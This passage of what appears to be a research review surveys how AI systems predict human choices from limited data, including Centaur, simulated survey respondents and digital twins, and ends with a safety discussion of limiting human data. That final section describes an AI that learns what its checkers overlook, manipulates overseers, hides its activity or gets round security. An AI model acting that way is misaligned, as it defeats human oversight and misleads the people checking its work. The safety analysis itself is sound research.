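Zhu, Yan and Griffiths varied the number of equations and found that 10,000 worked as well as a million, but they didn't vary the amount of human data, so their experiment doesn't show how few human choices the regression needs. Repeating the test with 100 or 1,000 human choices would show whether arithmetic can replace human data or only helps when there is plenty of it.

### New people and new problems

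All these results come from artificial tasks with small stakes. In the two-by-two games, for example, the bonus was at most 50 cents. The participants were mostly online workers or people who came to a university laboratory, and models fitted to one of these groups can fail on the other. The pretrained network had a squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems but about 0.028 on choices13k.

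Part of the reason is that online workers' choices are closer to an even split. A model in which some of them guess and the rest choose more noisily than people in the laboratory accounts for more than half of the difference between the two data sets. A developer could estimate the share who guess and the extra noise from a small sample of the new group, so predicting a new population doesn't always require a large new data set.

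People's choices may be harder to predict in new kinds of problem. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, because their 500 new games came from the same generator as the original ones. In the lottery tests by Andrews and colleagues, prospect theory predicted behavior in new kinds of lottery better than a random forest did.

But theory worked less well when Marantz and Plonsky described the gambles in words. They asked a language model to judge each description by the tendencies in BEAST, for example by saying which option had the better worst case, and fitted a regression to its answers. The regression's squared error was 0.0395, over three times that of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. With numerical gambles, by contrast, models that combine theory and machine learning beat fine-tuned GPT-4o. BEAST was designed for stated payoffs and probabilities and doesn't describe how people interpret a phrase like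 "a larger possible gain".

GPT-4o needed only 900 of the worded problems for training and validation, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

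## Foundation models of human choice

Networks trained on gambles can predict how people choose between gambles, but not how they memorise letters or work out which slot machine pays best. A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and serves many different tasks. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced one meant to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. *Nature* published the final version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in July 2025.

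### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues built a data set called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 each. In some experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines. In others, they remembered letters, predicted the weather from tarot cards or picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

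The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each response from the text before it. Only the responses counted towards the log loss, so the training didn't reward predicting the instructions.

The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added *low-rank adapters*. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, X, by large matrices of learned numbers. An adapter adds a correction to the result of one such multiplication:

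output = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

W is the original matrix, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. L₁ has 8,000 rows but only 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain 128,000. The correction reduces 8,000 inputs to eight numbers, so it can respond to only eight combinations of them. The adapters added 0.15% to Llama's parameters, or roughly 100 million numbers. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. It went through the data only once because further passes led to overfitting.

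### Predicting new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, such as prospect theory for gambles. They then tested it on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table shows the log loss per response.

| Test | Random guessing | Llama | Specialised models | Centaur |
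|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | varies | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Three slot machines | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | – | 1.92 | – | 1.65 |

Centaur had a perplexity of 1.55 on new participants, compared with 1.75 for the specialised models. It beat Llama in every experiment and the specialised models in all but one.

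Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, but this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur could adapt to each person because its input included all of that person's earlier choices in the session.

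The "new story" test used a game called the two-step task. In the usual version, people choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another. On the planet, they ask one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly. Psych-101 included this version, but the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, so Centaur was tested on a familiar problem described in new words.

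The slot-machine test changed the problem itself by using three machines. Psych-101 had games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model, with parameters fitted to a two-machine game, did only slightly better than guessing, while Llama did much better without any fitting.

Logical reasoning was further from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had left out all experiments on it. They also tested six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur had a lower log loss than Llama in all six, although the difference in one could easily be due to chance.

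### What the text and the choices each contribute

Llama alone nearly matched the specialised models on new participants without any training on Psych-101. Its training text may have included articles about these experiments. Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised the experiments' instructions, but their check wouldn't show whether its training text described the results.

In two of the tests, the models can be compared with random guessing. In the magic-carpet task, Llama alone achieves about a third of Centaur's improvement over guessing, and fine-tuning on the ten million human choices adds the other two-thirds. In the task with three slot machines, Llama alone achieves about 70% of the improvement. The gain from fine-tuning seems to come from the behavioural data and not from the extra training itself. Binz and colleagues tested three versions of Llama fine-tuned for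 other purposes, such as reasoning or following instructions, and none predicted people better than the original.

Llama's share isn't all due to text, because both models also received the participant's earlier choices. To measure the effect of this history, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict choices without it in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. Centaur then only matched the specialised models, whereas with the history it did better than the estimated limit for a forecast that ignores earlier choices.

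The size of the base model matters too. Minitaur, trained with the same method from a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, predicted well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones. The researchers don't appear to have trained versions on fewer experiments or participants, so there is no learning curve to show how many of the ten million choices Centaur needed.

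### Whether Centaur understands the tasks

Earlier choices can reveal lasting preferences, such as a dislike of risk, but also habits that have little to do with the task, such as alternating between two keys. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the input described no task. When they removed the earlier choices, however, it did worse than specialised models in some other tasks.

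Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They changed its input in three ways:

- **No instructions.** They removed the description of the task but kept the record of what the person saw, chose and received. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the description with an order to always answer J. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly, but Centaur again beat the specialised models in all four tasks.
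- **Choices only.** They removed everything except the person's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models in two of the four tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. The choices-only result is strong evidence that such patterns matter, because the specialised models had information about the task and Centaur had none. The misleading instructions are a weaker test, because the record showed a person who kept pressing other keys, and a good forecaster would conclude that this person was ignoring the instructions. Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses the rest of the input too.

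Binz and colleagues did not respond when Live Science asked them about this critique for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the critique doesn't refute the wider project but does shift the burden of proof. Ding said the critique was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

A test on programmers gives some support to Centaur. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used around 25,500 responses from nine studies in which about 700 people read computer code. Participants did tasks such as working out what a program would print or rating how readable it was. Centaur matched these responses more closely than Llama did, although Psych-101 covers much simpler tasks.

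Lehmen and colleagues also removed parts of the input. Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier trials and responses, and gained more from information about the task. The opposite result would be more likely if fine-tuning had taught Centaur only to exploit sequences of choices. But the study compared Centaur only with Llama, so it doesn't show whether a model designed for programming tasks would predict programmers better.

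### Predicting one step and simulating a whole session

A model can predict each choice well from the previous ones and still be unable to simulate a person. Suppose someone presses A 55 times, notices that A has stopped giving rewards, and presses B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule generates the whole session, starting from A, every choice is A.

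Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur by feeding its own choices back into its input. In one game, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model better than Llama did when it saw the true history, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Because the learning model's choices stood in for human ones, this part of the study tests Centaur as a model of people only indirectly.

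They also used the horizon task, in which people try two machines a few times and then get either one or six free choices. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it played alone. This seems to conflict with the original study, where Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did in the same task and earned about as much (54.1 points per choice, against 52.8 for people). The two teams summarised the choices differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

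In a third task, people sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Psych-101 didn't include this task, and a specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did, such as sticking to the old rule.

An AI planning a long interaction with someone would have to simulate their choices several steps ahead, before seeing any of them. Centaur would therefore probably be less useful for such planning than its low log loss suggests.

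### Prediction without a theory

Many critics object less to Centaur's predictions than to the claim that it is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

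In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term *ascription fallacy* for inferring that a system works like a person because it produces the same output. They list what theories of human learning require for the two-step task, including learning from each reward as it arrives, planning with the odds of reaching each planet, and a limited working memory. Centaur met only one requirement, keeping earlier events available, which counted for a sixth of the total score.

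Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five language models information about how rewards work in the two-step task, without fine-tuning them on human choices. The models' log losses came close to Centaur's. If this holds up, a short description of a task could replace much of the behavioural data. But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough. They couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted the answers. They also used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time, so the counts are a poor estimate of its probabilities.

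Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind but could serve as a benchmark for theories. The *Nature* paper illustrates how this could work with an earlier experiment, in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this explanation didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority.

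The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula scored 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for DeepSeek-R1's rule. It has only two parameters, which the researchers fitted to each participant. Like BEAST, the formula is a compressed form of human data, and a developer could give it to a system that had never received the original choices.

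### A larger data set

Binz and colleagues invited other researchers to help build a successor to Psych-101. The result, Psych-201, covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. That is about 3.5 times as many participants and 2.4 times as many responses as in Psych-101.

The new study found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at modelling human behaviour, and that this effect grows with each new generation of models. A more capable assistant therefore isn't necessarily better at predicting people, and a developer who wants to predict them may do better to start from the raw model.

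### Centaur and small amounts of human data

Centaur's base model, Llama, learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the ten million human choices used to train Centaur are a large data set in themselves. Centaur is therefore not an example of a strategic AI that learned without human data and was then given a little. Its adapters are small compared with Llama, but they work by adjusting what Llama had already learned.

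The result for Llama matters more for a human-data budget. Its log loss on new participants was only 0.02 higher than that of models fitted to other people's choices in the same experiments. A budget that counted only recorded choices would leave out the text Llama was trained on, as it would for Allie, which also started from a language model. If the budget covered only training, it would also leave out the choices in the model's input, which numbered more than a hundred by the end of an average session.

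To find out how much the ten million choices in Psych-101 could teach without other text, researchers would have to train a network that had never read human writing. Binz and colleagues suggest training new kinds of network on the data from scratch, though their aim is to study how the mind is organised. Such a network would have to learn English from the transcripts as well as how people choose. Researchers could avoid this for slot machines and gambles by presenting the tasks as numbers, but picking the odd one out of a tablet, a fox and a vent requires knowing what the words mean.

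## Language models as simulated survey respondents and game players

Centaur predicts people after training on millions of recorded choices. An ordinary language model can also predict people without such training, if its prompt describes them. A *simulated participant* is a language model prompted to answer or play as a described person would. The description may be a few demographic facts, an interview transcript, or the person's answers to earlier survey questions. The prompt then gives a new question or the rules of a game.

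The idea of simulating people with language models spread quickly around 2023. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with introducing "silicon samples", groups of simulated people who stand in for survey respondents. The economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic agents. In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher and colleagues (2023) had models act out the participants in known experiments. They argued that the model's training data should contain nothing about the experiment, because the model might otherwise repeat the published result. They admitted that this is hard to ensure when someone else has trained the model on a huge amount of text.

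### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered surveys, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their first set of answers.

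The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of people's attitudes and circumstances. The researchers dropped questions that nearly duplicated interview questions and never gave the model the answer it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
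| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, which gives 87% for the interview. Some later papers quote results from earlier versions of the study, which used GPT-4o. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes 83%, and *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) quotes 85%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. On a scale where the most common answer scores 0% and people's own consistency scores 100%, demographics score 5%, the interview 50%, and the interview and survey together 67%.

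A forecaster can also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which kept 74% of the full interview's advantage over demographics. The remaining passages came from all parts of the conversation, though, so an interview that stopped after 24 minutes might do worse. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7% accuracy, so most of the useful information was in what people said, not how they said it.

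The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten test questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, an interviewee who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

### What other people's answers can replace

Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, which were not pretrained on text, to predict each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. Training them required other people's answers to the same question.

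| People who had answered the question | Accuracy of the trees | Difference from Opus 5.5 with the interview, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% | −11.8 |
| 50 | 60.9% | −8.5 |
| 100 | 66.9% | −2.5 |
| 200 | 69.8% | +0.4 |
| 400 | 71.2% | +1.8 |
| 841 | 72.6% | +3.2 |

When trained on about 200 people, the trees matched Opus 5.5 if it had either the interview or the survey answers, but they needed all 841 people to match it when it had both. So a system without a language model could predict these attitudes fairly well from a few hundred completed questionnaires, as long as they included the question whose answers it had to predict. The language model can try to predict answers to a question that nobody in the study has answered.

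Combining data on the individual with data on other people worked best. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, scored 69.0% when given a person's interview and survey answers. Fine-tuning it on other participants' answers raised this to 75.2%. A version fine-tuned with only demographics as input reached 62.2%, so fine-tuning on other people's answers worked much better when the model also had detailed data on the individual.

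### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A simulation built from one person's data is often called a *digital twin*. Twin-2K-500, one of the largest data sets for building digital twins, covers 2,058 Americans. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the data set's standard test, in which a model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others.

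This much data about a person doesn't always help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) compared twins built from rich individual data with simulations given only demographics. The twins were 74.8% accurate and the demographic simulations 74.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guessing scored 62.9%.

This seems to conflict with the 12-point gain that Park and colleagues found. The difference in questions is more likely to be the main reason than a better model, since their GPT-4o version also gained from interviews. Peng and colleagues tested predictions that went beyond the kind of data the twins were built from, while Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion and family, topics people had discussed in the interviews.

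Other tests also show that a twin can look accurate without representing the individual well. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models people's survey histories from before 2023 and tested the models on answers from after their training data ended. The histories brought the overall mix of answers closer to the real one, but predictions for individuals remained weak. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models' estimates of personality stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low while revealing little about any one person.

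Interviews were also of little use for predicting what people did with money. In Park and colleagues' games, participants made choices such as how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had an average error of 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics, while predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's first and second choices.

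The simulated players were also more selfish than real people. In one game, players could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. People sent 68% of their money on average, but the simulations that used interviews and surveys sent 52%. An AI may therefore learn little about how someone will bargain or cooperate from two hours of them talking about their life.

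### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers often want to know how a message or situation changes people's answers on average, which doesn't require predicting each person's answer. They can simulate one group that sees a message and another that doesn't, then compare the groups' average answers.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results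 can't explain it. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still similar to that of combined expert forecasts.

A high correlation means that the model can distinguish large effects from small ones, but its estimates can still all be several times too large. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, simulations based on interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those based on demographics by 8.2. If researchers used the interview simulations to plan four of these experiments, they would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group, but the real effects require 21 to 145.

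Simulations also reproduce main effects more often than interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

More human data can help here too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In entirely new studies, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely.

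### Too little variety

Suppose 70% of people with a certain background support a policy. A model that knows only their background is right most often if it predicts that each of them supports it, but the simulated group then supports the policy unanimously. Good predictions of individuals can therefore produce a misleading picture of the population.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, studied this lack of variety in GPT-3.5, and the problem persists in current models. When Opus 5.5 was given only people's demographics, its answers had 70% of the spread of real answers, according to Park and colleagues. The simulated people were also more stereotyped, with an average correlation of 0.57 between their attitudes and their political ideology, compared with 0.26 for real people. Adding interviews and surveys raised the spread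 to 87% and lowered the correlation to 0.38.

To test whether the simulations captured individuals, Park and colleagues compared them with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

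The results can also depend on the prompt and the model. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) lists prompt bias among the problems Aher and colleagues raised. Park and colleagues tried several prompts on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy, which suggests that wording matters less when the model has plenty of information about someone. Changing the model made a larger difference. GPT-4o's demographic simulations varied nearly as much as real people, so newer models aren't better in every way.

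### Correcting a simulation with a few real answers

One way to reduce these errors is to ask a small number of real people and measure how far the simulation is off. Suppose that a pollster simulates 10,000 people, and 60% of the simulated people support a policy. The pollster then asks 100 of the real people, chosen at random, and compares their answers with the simulated ones. (These numbers are invented.)

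| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Real no | 15 | 37 | 52 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The simulation overstated support by 10 points among these 100 people, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%. Its standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 real answers alone. This makes it as precise as a survey of about 130 people. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*.

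A poor simulation can make the estimate worse. If the simulation had been wrong about 35 of the 100 people instead of 20, with the same 10-point bias, the standard error would be 5.9 points. The pollster can avoid this by giving the simulation a weight *w*:

estimate = real share + *w* × (simulated share among all 10,000 − simulated share among the 100)

With *w* = 1, this is the estimate of 50% from before. The best weight here is about 0.62, which gives 49.2% with a standard error of 4.0 points. When the simulated group is much larger than the real one, the best weight makes *n* real answers worth about

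*n* / (1 − ρ²)

answers, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. In this example, ρ is 0.61, so the 100 answers are worth about 160.

The correction therefore helps more when the simulation distinguishes well between people. For six numerical questions in the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.67 between people's answers and those of simulations built from interviews with them. At that correlation, 100 real answers would be as informative as about 180. In the economic games, where the correlation was 0.11, they would be as informative as 101. The pollster would also have to interview everyone being simulated, which costs far more than running the model. Once the interviews existed, a simulated answer cost about 0.3 cents and a human one 12 cents.

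In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when methods like this improve the precision of experiments, and provide software for dividing a budget between human and simulated answers. They treat simulated answers as extra measurements, not substitutes for people.

Generating more simulated answers can create false confidence if researchers rely on them alone. Suppose the model answers yes 60% of the time but the true share is 50%. With 10,000 simulated answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 61%, which excludes the true share. With 92 or fewer, the interval would typically be wide enough to include it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use. For yes-or-no questions, it interprets that number as how many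 real people the model is worth. The model in this example is worth about 92 people, however many answers it generates.

Existing surveys can also provide the human data. Park and colleagues found that the 2022 General Social Survey matched their sample's overall mix of answers better than any of their simulations did. But the simulations predicted individuals' answers better than guessing the survey's most common answer for everyone, which was right only 56.3% of the time. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* starts from a conventional estimate and has a language model adjust it. On questions left out of training, the adjusted estimate's error was 12% lower than a statistical model's and 19% lower than the national figure's.

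### Tuning players on one game

Manning and Horton used a small human sample to choose the prompts in *General Social Agents*, the source of the 1,500 games mentioned earlier. They began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

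In the original experiment, most of the 108 students chose 17, 18 or 19. Without special instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of its games. The KL divergence of its choices from the students' was 2.7, even though the experiment was published in 2012 and might well have been in its training text.

The researchers then wrote ten prompts based on level-*k* theory and calculated which mixture of them best matched the students' choices. The prompt for a player who varies between one, two and three steps of reasoning received a weight of 47%, and another covering zero to five steps received 34%. The mixture lowered the KL divergence to 0.3.

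A good fit to one game could be a coincidence, so *General Social Agents* tested the same mixture on two versions with different payoffs, which 125 other students had played. The KL divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in one and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. Prompts without a relevant theory failed this test. A mixture of players who each always picked a fixed number matched the first game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both new versions. A set of historical figures, which tuning weighted mostly toward Julius Caesar, barely matched even the first game.

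Manning and Horton then recruited 955 people online to play four new games with smaller numbers. The tuned mixture cut the KL divergence by 53% to 73% compared with plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, it also predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding original games did. A model with the right general theory can therefore predict people better than data copied from a different group.

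The largest test used games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 that differed in their ranges, bonuses and rules. In some, players gained by cooperating, and in others only one could win the bonus. About three people played each game. The table shows the geometric average of how much more probability the tuned mixture gave to people's actual choices.

| Compared with | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|
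| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Even guess | 1.22 |

The advantage over an even guess, about 0.2 nats per choice, is the smallest in the table, so the even guess also beat the other three methods. The gap with the cognitive hierarchy model might have been smaller if the researchers had fitted τ to these games instead of using the standard value.

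The tuning used only 108 human choices, and the two other versions provided 125 more for checking. But GPT-4o had to interpret the prompts for each new game using what it had already learned from human writing, so the experiment doesn't show that 108 choices would be enough for a system without that earlier training.

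## Whether a limit on human data makes a restricted AI safer

Developers who want an AI to predict people can train it on millions of recorded choices, or start from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. Some safety researchers instead want an AI that does useful technical work with as little information about people as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged the field to put more effort into such systems. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI that represents what people prefer, approve of or do.

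One of the main reasons given for limiting human data is that people have to check the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its developers first test the AI on invented cities. The designs look good and come with supporting arguments. An AI with a model of human approval may have aimed partly for designs that look good to the checkers, like a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. An AI without such a model can't target the checkers' weak points, so its good-looking designs are more likely to be good.

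For example, suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and the checkers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If another AI has learned what the checkers overlook and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, only 60% of its approved designs are good, even though the checkers are as careful as before.

Some of this problem remains even without human models, because developers who keep changing a system until its designs pass their checks are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when developers change the system, not throughout its operation.

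Kumar and Garrabrant's other main reason is that developers make mistakes. A faulty AI might look for ways round security, hide its activity or manipulate its overseers, and a good model of human psychology would help it do all three. They call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They also worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

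Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes STEM AI, which would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expects such an AI to be much less able to trick people. It might also be easier to check than other AIs, because overseers would only have to detect whether it represents people at all. With other AIs, they would have to tell helpful reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, which is probably harder.

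### What an AI gives up by not modelling people

Hubinger thinks that a STEM AI could bring enormous benefits, for example by helping cure major diseases. But it couldn't help make other AIs safe, since that requires reasoning about what people want. Its inventions might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build but no easier to control.

An AI with limited human data would also be harder to use, because people would have to turn each problem into a precise specification. Kumar and Garrabrant note that specifications usually leave out things people care about.

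A system that knows little about people can still be dangerous. Hubinger expects that the most capable STEM AIs would tend to develop goals that conflict with people's, and points out that a system that considers only its own domain could still build another that considers more. An AI seeking more resources would also have a reason to learn about the people who control them, and the results on small amounts of human data suggest that it might learn quickly. Withholding human data therefore seems most useful for systems that are only moderately superhuman in their domain and have little contact with the outside world.

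Giving up human feedback can also make an AI less safe. Overseers teach an AI something about themselves when they comment on how it reasons, and not just on its results, but without those comments it might reach correct answers by reasoning that nobody can follow. Whether to give up the feedback depends mostly on how well oversight works. An AI that has never learned about people looks more attractive if overseers can't reliably spot manipulation. Otherwise, there is little reason to do without their feedback.

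### What a budget would count

A developer who allows an AI some human data has to decide how to measure it. The table measures data from earlier sections in two possible units to show how much the results differ.

| Human data | Decisions | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chess games by one player | 800 | 1 |
| 30 minutes of recorded driving | 18,000 | up to 200 |
| Students' choices in the 11–20 money game | 108 | 108 |
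| A two-hour interview | 0 | 1 |
| The rule that people reason 1.5 steps ahead on average | 0 | 0 |

A cap on the number of decisions would restrict the driving data most, even though a driver's decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A cap on the number of people would allow unlimited data about one person, who might be the AI's overseer. A cap on the number of games would be no better, because a chess game contains dozens of decisions and the money game only one per player. None of these caps would cover the rule in the last row.

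Bits seem like a fairer unit, because they measure information. Maia4All, which adapts to a chess player from 20 games, reaches a perplexity of 4.30 on the player's later moves, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less*. At that perplexity, recording a move takes log₂ 4.3 ≈ 2.1 bits. The 800 moves in 20 games therefore carry about 1,700 bits, or 210 bytes, about the size of two English sentences.

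However, this figure assumes that the recipient already has Maia4All's predictions. If all 35 or so legal moves in a typical position were equally likely, each move would take 5.1 bits and the same games would contain about 4,100 bits. The better an AI already predicts people, the fewer bits a given record contains, so a cap measured this way would allow more records as the AI learned.

The 210 bytes are also useful only when added to a population model, and even then the benefit is small. Maia-2, the population model behind Maia4All, has a perplexity of 4.53 without any of the player's games. Adding the 210 bytes lowers it to 4.30, which saves about 0.08 bits per move, or 61 bits over another 800 moves.

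### Human data that a budget could miss

Several of the systems in earlier sections received human data by routes that a count of games or decisions would miss:

- The anchored search in Diplomacy judged positions with a network that had learned from human games.
- The same search considered only orders that people were likely to give, which ruled out most of what people wouldn't do before the search began.
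- Laidlaw and Dragan trained their model of *Overcooked* players without human games, but checked some of its settings against human play.
- BEAST, the theory of how people choose between gambles, has parameters fitted to real choices.
- The self-play drivers listed as having no human data started where real cars had started and headed for the same destinations.
- Allie began as a language model. Computer code also carries information about people, since programmers write comments for each other and a history of bug fixes is a record of human mistakes.
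- A system can learn about its users while it is working. Three minutes of watching someone play *Overcooked* was enough to pick up some of their habits.

The task itself can also give the AI information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer, and it would be hard to specify a transit system without describing its passengers.

Approving or rejecting an AI's work also gives it human data. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so 1,700 verdicts could carry as much information as the 20 chess games. The verdicts would also cover exactly what an AI would need to know to fool its overseers.

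A strict limit on human data would have to cover settings, theories, lists of options and feedback as well as recorded behaviour, during both training and use. This might be feasible for mathematics, where a computer program can check the proofs. An AI that writes software for people or helps to run a company couldn't do its job under such a limit.

### Evidence from filtering training data

Nobody appears to have removed human behaviour from an AI's training data and measured how well the AI then predicted people. The closest evidence comes from experiments that removed a single topic from the training data.

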